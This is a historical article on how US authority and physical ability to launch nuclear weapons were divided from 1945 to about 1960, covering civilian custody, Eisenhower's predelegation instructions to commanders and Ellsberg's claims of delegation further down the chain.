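# Predelegated launch authority and how many people could have started a nuclear war

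## Authority, ability and civilian custody, 1945 to 1953

Nuclear command and control is the body of people, procedures and equipment through which a government decides to use nuclear weapons, sends the order to its forces and prevents any use it has not ordered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Most discussion of nuclear risk treats each of them as one actor, and at the top that is roughly accurate. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, found that in practically every nuclear-armed state a single head of state appears to hold the power to order nuclear use. (NC3 is the military abbreviation for nuclear command, control and communications.)

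At various times, some of the commanders, crews and guards who handle nuclear weapons could have fired one without waiting for the head of state. Whether nine actors or far more could have started a nuclear war depends on how one counts these people. The count also affects what one can learn from the absence of nuclear war since 1945, which implies a much smaller risk per actor if there were thousands of actors than if there were nine.

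### Authority, conditional authority and bare ability

Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of a nuclear weapon. An American president has this right, but a missile officer does not. A leader can also grant it conditionally through predelegation, which gives commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies, such as when an attack has killed the leader or cut communications with the capital. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly issued such instructions in the 1950s. A commander with these instructions may act on his own only once the emergency has arisen, and he may have to judge for himself whether it has.

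Launch capability is the physical ability to fire or detonate a weapon, with or without permission. A president has the authority to order a launch but cannot personally carry it out, since other people hold every weapon, while a crew with a working bomb and no lock on it can set it off without authority. It is now a settled norm that physical access to a weapon gives no right to decide on its use, but Wellerstein points out that this was far from obvious for roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age.

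A single unauthorised detonation would be a catastrophe, but it would become a nuclear war only if others fired too, either the country attacked or the government whose weapon was used, if it decided to commit the rest of its forces. So a person's chance of starting a nuclear war is the chance that he fires multiplied by the chance that others then fire. For a president who orders an all-out attack on a nuclear-armed enemy, the chance of a reply is close to one. For a lone bomber crew it could be much lower, depending largely on whether the enemy could tell a rogue shot from the start of an attack. Before August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, no other country could have answered an American detonation with a nuclear weapon.

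### How an order reaches a crew

The American chain of command is the best documented. It runs through some 250 ground, space and airborne systems, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but has few human steps. Several of those steps are subject to a safeguard called the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical launch step alone.

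The rule does not apply to the decision itself, which no second official has to approve. If sensors pick up an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other advisers. They may argue with him, but once he has decided, they must transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). William Perry, a former secretary of defense, has confirmed that the secretary mainly advises and that a determined president could go around him. Wellerstein (2016) argues in *The President and the Bomb* that the system's whole purpose is to ensure that the president, and only the president, can authorise a nuclear attack whenever he needs to, so people who look for a check at this point misunderstand it.

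Next the president has to prove who he is. A military aide follows him with a satchel, the "football", which holds war-plan options and emergency procedures. The president himself carries a laminated card of codes, the "biscuit", which he uses to identify himself to the Pentagon (Burr, 2025). An officer there checks his identity but has no say in whether the order is wise.

A command post then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short coded order to the forces. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the main posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Global Operations Center of US Strategic Command in Omaha, and aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys the posts on the ground. From this point the two-person rule applies in full. Officers handle the authentication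 codes in pairs so that none of them can send a valid order alone.

The message goes to missile silos, bombers and submarines. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers each check it against codes they keep in a safe, then turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Bomber crews also check the message together, and submarines divide the steps among more of the crew. In storage and maintenance, where there is no order to check, the two-person rule prevents a technician or guard from being alone with the weapon.

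Requiring a second person to take part in a launch can make an unauthorized launch much less likely. If, for illustration, one officer in ten thousand would fire without orders given the chance, and officers were paired at random and decided independently, both would be willing in only one pair in a hundred million. The risk is higher if one officer persuades or threatens the other, or if both hold the same false belief.

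The rule also gives crews no role in judging the orders they receive. In 1973 the Air Force dismissed Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Officers might still refuse in a real case, as Wellerstein acknowledges, but he doubts that this is reassuring, because drills train people to carry out a valid order within minutes and not to question it.

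### Always and never

Two conflicting demands, which Cortino and Murphy describe as the "always/never" requirement, shape this whole chain. The forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order, under any conditions, and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without presidential authority.

Each safeguard against a wrongful launch is one more thing that can fail when the order is real. A coded lock that stops a thief also stops a loyal crew whose code has not arrived. The president's identity card keeps out impostors, but it can go missing. By Burr's account, Jimmy Carter once sent his to the dry cleaner's in a suit, and Ronald Reagan's turned up in a shoe after he was shot in 1981. A government that fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation, can protect itself by giving authority or working weapons to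 more people, but each of them might then fire wrongly. The number of people who could start a nuclear war is largely a by-product of how a government balances the risk of a wrongful launch against the risk of being unable to carry out a real order at a given moment.

In the first years after 1945 the United States settled it heavily in favour of "never".

### Truman's halt, August 1945

President Harry Truman gave no explicit order to drop the atomic bombs on Japan. In Wellerstein's reconstruction, officials showed Truman the bombing order, but he had not issued it and it did not need his approval. He could have stopped it, though it is unclear whether he knew that a second bomb would follow the first so soon. Civilian control did extend to the choice of targets. In an argument about sparing Kyoto, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, insisted on a veto over the objections of General Leslie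 Groves, the head of the bomb project. But the only two uses of nuclear weapons in war were closer to military discretion than to presidential command.

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told military leaders to use no more atomic weapons without his express authority. A third bomb was on its way, and Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, give 19 August as the planned date. Burr attributes Truman's order to his shock at the mass civilian deaths. The order is the nearest thing to a starting date for presidential control, though for three more years no written policy settled who could order the use of another bomb.

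In the meantime Truman kept control more crudely, by not letting the military have the weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it custody of all atomic weapons, meaning that it physically held and guarded the weapons or their essential parts. Only the president could direct the commission to hand any over. The Act had no provision on who could order their use, but civilian custody meant the air force could not launch an atomic attack on its own, whatever its generals believed about their authority.

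When the commissioners briefed Truman on 3 April 1947, the stockpile held about 13 weapons. None was assembled, and no competent assembly teams were available, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top secret internal account by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

### The custody dispute of 1948

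The armed services wanted custody of the bombs and pressed harder for it as relations with the Soviet Union worsened in 1948. In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee, the services' channel to the AEC, defined custody as accounting for the weapons, protecting them, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. The definition did not include deciding to use them. Custody and authority to use the weapons were separate issues, as Wellerstein (2025) stresses in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, but as long as the military lacked custody, it had no practical means of using them without authority.

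Secretary of Defense James Forrestal put the request to Truman at the White House on 21 July, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. His arguments were all for "always". He said that split control could cause confusion and a failure to act during a surprise attack, and that men who would use a weapon in battle needed constant practice with it. He added that the services could place bombs where they could be delivered promptly once the president approved, and that experience in handling them would improve later designs. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, replied that only the commission had the expertise to look after such complicated devices, and that in any case the choice between civilian and military control was Truman's to make.

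At the meeting, Truman said the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people, according to notes Lilienthal made that evening. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he was refusing the request. The technical half of Lilienthal's case was already weakening because the military was training its own technicians. By 1950 they did most of the inspection and maintenance, but Truman's objection did not depend on their competence.

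The same crisis produced the first written rule on who could order nuclear use. In May the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, had asked the National Security Council for a policy and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorise the use of atomic bombs themselves. The council responded with NSC 30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which Truman tacitly approved in September 1948. It required the military to plan for, and be ready to make, prompt and effective use of atomic weapons, but left the decision to use them in war to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". It also stated that, for the time being, nobody should try to decide in advance whether, when or in what circumstances the country would use them.

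That last conclusion, as written, left no room for predelegation, which is a decision made in advance about the circumstances of use. But NSC 30 did not rest on any statute that would have prevented a later president from changing course. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority largely to policy tradition. It describes NSC 30 as the first codification of that authority and the president's role as commander-in-chief as its usual legal justification.

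### How closely authority and ability matched

The nuclear core of a late-1940s bomb, which contained the fissile material, could be stored apart from the casing, conventional explosives and electronics, which officials called the non-nuclear assembly. Until 1950 the AEC held both. To use a bomb, the Air Force had to obtain it from an AEC site, have a team assemble it, load it on one of a few specially modified bombers and fly it to a base within reach of the target. General John Montgomery, director of operations at Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, estimated that in 1948 and 1949 this would have taken five or six days from the president's order. Kohn and Harahan's *Strategic Air Warfare* (1988), a group interview with four retired Air Force generals, gives his estimate in a note. While the AEC held the bombs, neither a bomber crew nor a general could have launched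 a nuclear attack without the AEC's cooperation or an armed seizure of its stores.

The armed seizure would not have been difficult. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the commission had eleven employees and the military had about 500 people, including two assembly teams of 77 men each and some 200 guards. From June 1949, all the storage sites operated in a similar way. By then civilian custody rested on law, keys and habit, and soldiers did nearly all the work and all the guarding.

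General Curtis LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, recalled in the interview that he had sent someone to talk to the man who held the key, because he was going to take the bombs if one morning "there wasn't any Washington". He met no objection. Asked whether he could have started a war, LeMay said absolutely not, but then said that if the country had been under attack and no orders were coming, he would have released the weapons "under certain circumstances". His former colleagues were visibly uneasy, and one of them, General Leon Johnson, wanted nothing on the record to suggest that LeMay or anyone else could start a nuclear war alone.

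LeMay was an old man recalling an unwritten arrangement. He could remember neither the keyholder's name nor the date, though General Jack Catton, who was also there, placed it around 1948 or 1949. The story may have become exaggerated over time. But the staffing at Baker makes it plausible that LeMay could have obtained the bombs, and the arrangement he described amounted to predelegation without the president's consent. The people able to use a nuclear weapon in this period probably included, besides Truman, a very small number of senior officers who could have obtained the bombs in an emergency and had the aircraft to deliver them.

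### The cores move, 1950 to 1953

Civilian custody began to weaken with the Korean War. In the summer of 1950 Truman let the military store non-nuclear assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, so that in a crisis only the cores would have to cross the ocean. The cores stayed with the AEC in the United States, which was a fairly effective safeguard because officers overseas could not set off a nuclear explosion without them.

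On 6 April 1951 Truman went further and authorised the transfer of nine complete weapons to the Air Force, the first in direct military control since the Second World War. Gordon Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, learned at the White House that the president had already decided. Truman named the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, as his personal representative for custody of the weapons, which went to Guam in late June. Catton recalled that bombers based there could have delivered atomic weapons in Korea within about sixteen hours of the president's decision. Two or three years earlier, a first strike would have taken five or six days. At least one AEC commissioner was by now calling the commission's custody "an empty concept".

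In September 1952 Truman approved an agreement on the general division of the stockpile. The Defense Department would have custody of all weapons overseas and as many at home as it needed for readiness, and the AEC would keep the rest. The agreement repeated that any use required the president's decision, which he would pass to the secretary of defense. A plan to give the military the entire stockpile went no further after the secretary of defense consulted the State Department and the AEC.

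Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, applied the new division to the cores. On 20 June he approved sending them overseas, in numbers equal to the non-nuclear assemblies already in place, to locations where the United States needed no other government's consent. The first shipments went to Guam and to carriers of the Atlantic and Pacific fleets. Launch authority had not changed since 1948, but the military now held the core, casing, aircraft and crew at those bases and on those ships. The main things keeping an officer from using the weapons were his orders and the people around him.

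## Eisenhower's advance authorisations, 1953 to 1960

By the mid-1950s, Eisenhower's advisers thought the 1948 policy against deciding in advance on the use of nuclear weapons was dangerous. Soviet bombers could reach the United States, and a president would have had very little time to learn of a raid, decide what to do and issue an order. If the first bombs fell on Washington, he might be killed before he could respond.

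Eisenhower responded by giving permission to use nuclear weapons in advance, for air defence in April 1956 and for a much wider range of emergencies in May 1957. The second authorisation had no effect until he approved detailed instructions to commanders, which took about two and a half years because he kept finding fault with the drafts.

### Air defence, April 1956

In August 1954 Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how technology could help against a surprise attack. Killian's panel reported in February 1955. It wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defence, and crews to engage a raid as soon as the warning system found it, while the bombers were still far from their targets. Getting the president's permission would take too long, so the panel asked for "advance authority for the instant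 use of atomic warheads". It thought the danger to people on the ground was small because the warheads had low yields and would explode high up. It estimated that all of them together would roughly equal one strategic weapon. These passages appear in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a collection of declassified papers from a research institute at George Washington University.

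A year later, on 15 March 1956, Eisenhower approved paragraph 11 of NSC 5602/1, a statement of basic national security policy. The paragraph placed nuclear weapons alongside the rest of the arsenal, for use in general war and in smaller operations as the president authorised. Eisenhower took note of a memorandum on presidential authorisation that the Joint Chiefs had sent the month before, and approved a new last sentence: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." The text is in The President and the Bomb, an online document collection to which Wellerstein contributes. The new sentence abandoned the 1948 position against advance decisions and reserved those decisions for the president, but it gave no commander any authority.

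On 4 April Eisenhower also directed that weapons still held by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) should pass to the military automatically in a "Defense Emergency". Under the terms the AEC agreed with the Pentagon, one such emergency was a major attack by Soviet-bloc or Chinese forces on American or allied troops overseas, and the head of a regional command could confirm that it had happened (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956). That commander could therefore trigger the transfer of the weapons still in civilian custody, but this did not give him the right to use them.

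Eisenhower gave the first advance authority to fire two weeks later, on 18 April, when he approved the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense" ("expenditure" is the military term for use). It let the armed forces use nuclear weapons against an air attack over the United States, its territories and the air defence zones off its coasts. At least one further provision is still secret. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, revised interception procedures put the authorisation into effect on 7 December 1956. The Air Force got its first nuclear-armed interceptors a few weeks later.

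This part of the policy soon became public. General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told *U.S. News and World Report* in September 1957 that he had the president's approval to use any weapon at his disposal, "without reference to anybody", if a hostile aircraft was in the system. He added that he would probably be on the phone to people when the weapon went off. The interview drew little reaction until a *New York Times* reporter cited it in October 1958. The Pentagon then issued clearer rules against discussing the subject.

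Air-defence weapons were also less likely than most to start a nuclear war. A crew that fired at an airliner by mistake would have caused a nuclear explosion over or near North America, but the Soviet Union would have suffered no damage to retaliate for. Eisenhower seems to have reasoned similarly. He regarded advance authority to hit military targets well away from civilians as "a very much less serious matter" (quoted in the National Security Archive's account of the policy).

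### The wider authorisation of May 1957

Extending advance authority beyond air defence took longer. A draft of 6 February 1957, which Wellerstein (2020) summarises in *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, let a commander act alone if he could not obtain a decision from the president, or if he judged that time and circumstances did not permit one. The second condition let him act without contacting Washington even if he had a working line. The draft did not cover minor attacks or attacks on minor forces. It limited him to the weapons and military targets that the situation required, and he had to report his actions immediately.

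The State Department had reservations but agreed. On 15 May two of its senior officials, Gerard Smith and Robert Bowie, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept predelegated authority for the head of Strategic Air Command to use nuclear weapons if a nuclear attack cut him off from the president, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

Eisenhower approved the new authorisation on 22 May. The best guide to its contents is *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a September 1958 analysis by James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, for Gordon Gray, the president's national security assistant. Lay wrote that the authorisation repeated the air-defence provisions and added defence against attack from the sea. It also allowed the use of nuclear weapons to defend American forces in foreign territory and international waters, which was substantially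 new, and provided for retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

None of this took effect in 1957. The Defense Department first had to write implementing instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and Eisenhower had to approve them. Until then, commanders outside air defence expected to receive authority but did not yet have it. In the Far East, for example, a command procedure of November 1956, since published by the Nautilus Institute, was based on the assumption that the regional commander would receive authority once fighting on a sufficient scale began.

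### Eisenhower finds fault with the drafts

At a meeting on 27 June 1958, Eisenhower objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for a fast response might require "greater delegation". Both remarks appear in the notes of his aide Andrew Goodpaster, which Burr (2001) describes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

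Dulles was more worried about allies. He expected the instructions to leak to their governments, which might then restrict the use of weapons based on their soil or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower thought the instructions could be kept secret, because only six or seven top commanders would read them and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Eisenhower also agreed that commanders must not use the authority in violation of agreements with host countries. Lay recorded that there were to be only three copies of the amended draft, and that each commander would later receive separate instructions in a single sealed copy.

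Lay's comments on the new draft show how hard it was to define an emergency in advance. The draft described an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or to major American forces, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. The draft also let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc or China. Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern war, it might belong to a country in the region instead. He also pointed out that once long-range weapons were involved, permission to strike all elements of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory, could turn defence into the equivalent of retaliation.

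A revised text reached Eisenhower on 19 December 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that he tested it by asking whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited the sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft in China in 1937 as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major engagement.

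The revised text barred pursuit into the Soviet Union unless the United States had come under attack, but Eisenhower noticed that it did not mention China. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, confirmed that the limit did not rule out an attack there. Eisenhower said that he might hit bases threatening American forces but would not hit Chungking with big weapons. Gray assured him that retaliation would be limited to removing the local threat, and Quarles said the instructions to each commander would cover such cases. Eisenhower kept the letter for further study and did not approve it that day.

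At the same meeting Eisenhower approved a plan to disperse more nuclear weapons to the forces, which increased commanders' ability to launch them, but he held back the authority to do so. He said he felt there was "increasing lack of control" over the weapons. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that dispersal did reduce control, but that weapons kept elsewhere might not arrive in time.

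Eisenhower approved a general set of instructions in early 1959, subject to revision. On 2 November he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles, that the language must not amount to "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He wanted to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and he asked Gates to meet the commanders so that they would all understand the instructions the same way. By the end of the year he had approved instructions to individual commanders. The last revision of the general instructions is dated 12 May 1960.

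### Who could act, and when

"Authorizing Commanders" was the instructions' term for the officers who held the authority. They headed either unified commands, which combined several services in one region, or specified commands, such as Strategic Air Command, which usually belonged to one service. The released papers include versions of the instructions for Strategic Air Command, the Atlantic and Europe. Burr writes that officials prepared instructions for each unified or specified commander, so there would have been a version for the commander in the Pacific too.

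Each commander could use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or his successor, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. The Joint Chiefs said the authority was an emergency measure, needed because an attack might disrupt communications. They required each commander to make sure he did not assume it "through accident or misinformation". The authority ended as soon as he could communicate with the president or a successor. What he could do under it depended on the type of attack.

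| Type of attack | When a commander could act alone | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Air or sea attack on the United States | When there was no time for a presidential decision | The attacking aircraft, ships or submarines |
| Major attack on large US forces abroad or at sea | When he could not reach the president, or had to act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
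| Nuclear attack on the United States | When communication with the president or his successors was impossible | The enemy identified as responsible, including its territory |

An attack on forces abroad qualified only if the enemy also showed "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (National Security Archive, 2001). A skirmish, or a shot at a single patrol plane, would not have qualified. Even when an attack qualified, a commander had to make every effort to consult the president that was consistent with preserving his command. The authority was also subject to agreements with the host country. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* applies this condition both to defending forces there and to retaliating from allied soil.

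Retaliation had the tightest conditions on paper, since the president kept the decision unless communications had failed completely. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. The Atlantic commander's instructions weakened this requirement by letting him assume such an attack once he had tried every available means of communication and established that contact was impossible. Contact could also fail for other reasons, such as a technical fault or atmospheric interference with radio. As one safeguard, he had to warn the crews of retaliating bombers that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

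### Nuclear weapons against a conventional attack

The second row of the table matters most to the question of who could have started a nuclear war, because a commander who retaliates after a real nuclear attack has not started one. At the December 1958 meeting, Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gray told him that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, and the final text kept this provision. As Burr notes, if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone, the American commander in Europe could have launched the first nuclear strike.

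Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it followed from his existing strategy. American and NATO plans relied on using nuclear weapons early in any large war in central Europe, and paragraph 11 had already integrated them with the rest of the arsenal. Under the instructions, commanders' authority depended on how much the United States stood to lose, whatever weapon the enemy used. If commanders had been required to wait for a nuclear attack, they would have had no authority to use nuclear weapons in the war that NATO planners thought they might lose without them.

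The ban on striking Soviet territory was meant to stop such a battle from becoming an all-out exchange. Its success would have depended on the Soviet leadership, which publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war. The danger of escalation was far greater than in air defence, because the first explosions would have killed Soviet soldiers during a war.

### Ellsberg, Felt and the delegation below

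Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, came to believe that far more than six or seven people had delegated authority. Around 1960 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and studied command and control for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander-in-chief in the Pacific. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he wrote that Eisenhower had secretly delegated authority to his theatre commanders for circumstances that included a loss of communications with Washington, which happened daily in the Pacific, and that these commanders had then delegated it to their own subordinates for similar crises. *The Doomsday Machine Summary* by GPAX, a peace group in the US Green Party, reproduces the passage.

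In an interview published by Naked Capitalism (2017), Ellsberg said that Felt had passed the authority to the Seventh Fleet, that officers there had passed it further down, and that majors and colonels could end up deciding that it was time to go. The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977) reports that, at a news conference in November 1977, he described one of these officers, a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and targets in Russia and China. The major "felt he could order these planes into action".

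The documents support the top of this chain. They show that Eisenhower predelegated authority to theatre commanders, partly because communications might fail. Ellsberg said this publicly more than twenty years before the government released the documents, which counts in favour of his account as a whole.

They also make the step from Felt to the Seventh Fleet plausible. Lay quoted a clause in the May 1957 authorisation that extended its use, where necessary, "to the level, but not below that" of commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, which included the commander of the Seventh Fleet. Under the draft that Lay reviewed, commanders of joint task forces of similar standing might also become Authorizing Commanders. So from the start the policy allowed more officers to hold the authority, probably some tens at most, than the six or seven men whom Eisenhower expected to read the instructions.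 The limit on readers would not by itself have prevented this, since a commander could give a subordinate his own order without showing him the president's text.

Eisenhower tried to prevent this. According to the National Security Archive, the fuller version of the December 1958 minutes shows he was concerned that commanders should not pass the authority to lower levels, such as the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. If Felt gave the authority to the Seventh Fleet on his own initiative, he went against the president's wishes, though arguably not against the words of the 1957 authorisation. Fleet officers who then gave it to their own subordinates would have gone below the lowest level the authorisation permitted.

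Ellsberg's word is the only evidence for delegation below the numbered fleets. None of the declassified papers that the National Security Archive listed in 1998 is an order from Felt or an instruction to him. In 1977 Ellsberg said he had seen written authority for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting, but nothing on the list fits that description. Ellsberg's brother hid the nuclear planning documents that Ellsberg had meant to leak, and they could not be found again. Wellerstein, who interviewed Ellsberg at length in 2018, wrote on his blog Restricted Data in 2023 that Ellsberg's recall was extraordinary and that much of the memoir drew on notes from the 1970s. He thought the book probably reported Ellsberg's experiences faithfully, though that does not make all its conclusions accurate, and he called for efforts to corroborate it.

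That distinction applies to the major at Kunsan. Ellsberg knew what the major told him, but the major may have been wrong about his authority, or may have meant only that nothing would physically stop him. He could have been dangerous in either case. An officer with 12 armed aircraft who believes he is allowed to launch them in an emergency is about as likely to do so as one with valid written permission.

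A commander who lost communications had authority under the instructions only if there was also an attack, or good reason to believe in one. But radio links that failed every day would have made it much harder to tell an ordinary outage from the first minutes of a war. If the Pacific instructions resembled the Atlantic ones, Felt could have treated prolonged silence as evidence of an attack after trying every other channel. Officers below him, cut off from Hawaii as well as Washington, would have had fewer channels to try.

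### Roman's question and Kennedy's decision

The political scientist Peter Roman gave Eisenhower's policy its best-known name in "Ike's Hair Trigger", a 1998 article in *Security Studies* covering the years 1953 to 1960. He finished it just before the first large release of documents that year, but in 2001 Burr still called it the basic study of Eisenhower's decisions. Roman assumed that predelegation had increased the danger of nuclear use, and he asked why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control" over something so important.

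Eisenhower gave these authorisations partly because he trusted his top commanders. He had been a general, and Burr writes that he was confident they would not exceed their instructions. He also thought the emergencies covered by the authorisations were unlikely, because he judged that Soviet leaders would not make decisions that destroyed their own country. Keeping the decision with the president alone would also have left the country open to a decapitation strike.

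Secrecy weakened that last argument. Advance authority discourages a decapitation strike only if the enemy knows about it, and the United States kept the arrangement hidden, apart from Partridge's remarks on air defence. It therefore did little to deter anyone from killing the president, though it could still have made retaliation possible after his death. "Hair trigger" describes the air-defence authority well. It fits the 1959 instructions less well as written, because so much had to go wrong before a commander could use them. It would fit the Pacific if Ellsberg was right about how far down the chain of command the authority had gone.

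Before John Kennedy took office, Goodpaster showed him a booklet with information about the predelegation instructions during a briefing on the president's emergency papers, according to Arms Control Today (2025). On 30 January 1961, ten days after the inauguration, Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, warned him about such advance decisions. Bundy wrote that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". A theatre commander is also the president's subordinate, so Bundy's warning does not confirm what Ellsberg said about majors and colonels.

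Kennedy left the instructions in force, so they applied through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes no formal decision by Kennedy, and the Archive's later commentary calls his reaffirmation tacit. In January 1963 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told other officials that predelegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. But fourteen months later McNamara recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version, which was basically the same as Eisenhower's.

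## Weapons without locks and the first coded locks, 1954 to 1977

While Eisenhower was deciding which commanders could use nuclear weapons without asking him, the United States was moving the weapons to the units that would fire them. The American stockpile grew about 27-fold between 1953 and 1967, and the military went from holding part of it to holding all of it. Thousands of weapons went to Europe, where some were mounted on other countries' aircraft. None had a coded lock until the early 1960s. Before then, whether someone could launch a weapon depended on whether he could reach it, who else was there and whether they would try to stop him.

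### The end of civilian custody

In December 1954 Eisenhower approved a plan to disperse weapons to operating bases at home and abroad. Commanders intended to use a large part of their weapons in the first few days of a war, and the Joint Chiefs did not want them to depend on resupply, according to the custody history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). In August 1955 Eisenhower decided that weapons of more than 600 kilotons, roughly 40 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, could also go to bases and ships, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep custody of them there.

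The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent civilian employees to bomber bases and to sea. Under an agreement of September 1955, nobody could insert the core of a high-yield bomb unless the AEC's custodian approved and was present. The military disliked the arrangement. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, argued that a civilian aboard a warship, even with a good cover story, could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In 1956 the commission let ships' captains act as its custodians, and by February 1957 officers had taken over the job ashore as well. The commission now relied on the same officers who would have to use the weapons in a war to make sure they didn't use them too soon. In an emergency, the custodian would compare a code word in an incoming message with one he held and, if they matched, transfer the weapons from the AEC to his own service.

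In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military custody of every dispersed weapon, whatever its yield. The AEC kept only a reserve at storage sites in the United States. By 1966 the reserve had shrunk to about 1,800 weapons, and the commission saw no practical purpose in holding them. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the military, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, ending the custody dispute that had once divided Lilienthal and Forrestal.

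| Year | Total US stockpile | Custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,161 | The military, which has held a few complete weapons since 1951, receives more cores for the casings it holds overseas |
| 1955 | 2,280 | The military holds dispersed weapons up to 600 kilotons, the AEC the rest |
| 1957 | 5,828 | Military officers act as the AEC's custodians for larger dispersed weapons |
| 1959 | 12,305 | The military holds about 82 per cent |
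| 1967 | 31,723 (the peak) | The military holds every finished weapon |

The services had hoped for more weapons. General James Gavin told Congress in the mid-1950s that the Army alone needed 151,000, including 106,000 for the battlefield.

A change in design mattered as much as the change in custody. Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had the core built in, so nobody could store it separately under guard. The nearest substitute was an arming plug, a small removable part that some of these weapons needed to detonate. A custodian could keep the plug apart from the weapon only if there would be time to put it back.

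### Weapons for allied forces

Some early arrangements for keeping American weapons in Europe were casual. The heads of the American and British air forces agreed orally in 1947 to build storage in Britain, and Winston Churchill later gave oral approval. The West German and Italian governments did not object when the United States asked to store weapons on their soil in the 1950s, and did not ask when or how it might use them, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*.

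Those weapons were for American forces, but in December 1957 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered NATO a stockpile that allied forces would also use. American detachments would hold the warheads in peacetime and release them to allied units in a war. Arms Control Today reports that the satchel that traveled with Eisenhower held instructions for making weapons available to these allies. The release was therefore supposed to begin with the president.

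American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. It did not use the word "custody", which Dulles seems to have introduced with his offer. NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that obtaining a weapon without authorisation would take an act of force, but nobody specified how much force.

How American custody worked depended on the weapon. Artillery shells and short-range rockets such as the Honest John normally stayed in storage. Even if a crew fitted the warhead to the rocket during an alert, an American custodian kept the core or the arming plug. The Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey had to be ready to launch too quickly for that, so an American officer and an allied officer each held one of the two keys needed to launch. The Pentagon's historians wrote that once the warhead was on the missile, American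 custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

American control was hardest to maintain over bombs on allied aircraft. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe ordered allied strike squadrons onto Quick Reaction Alert, and the procedures took effect that July. Each squadron he considered capable of the task kept two aircraft ready to leave within 15 minutes, each already carrying a nuclear bomb. Allied pilots had no authority to take off with the bombs until an American release order arrived.

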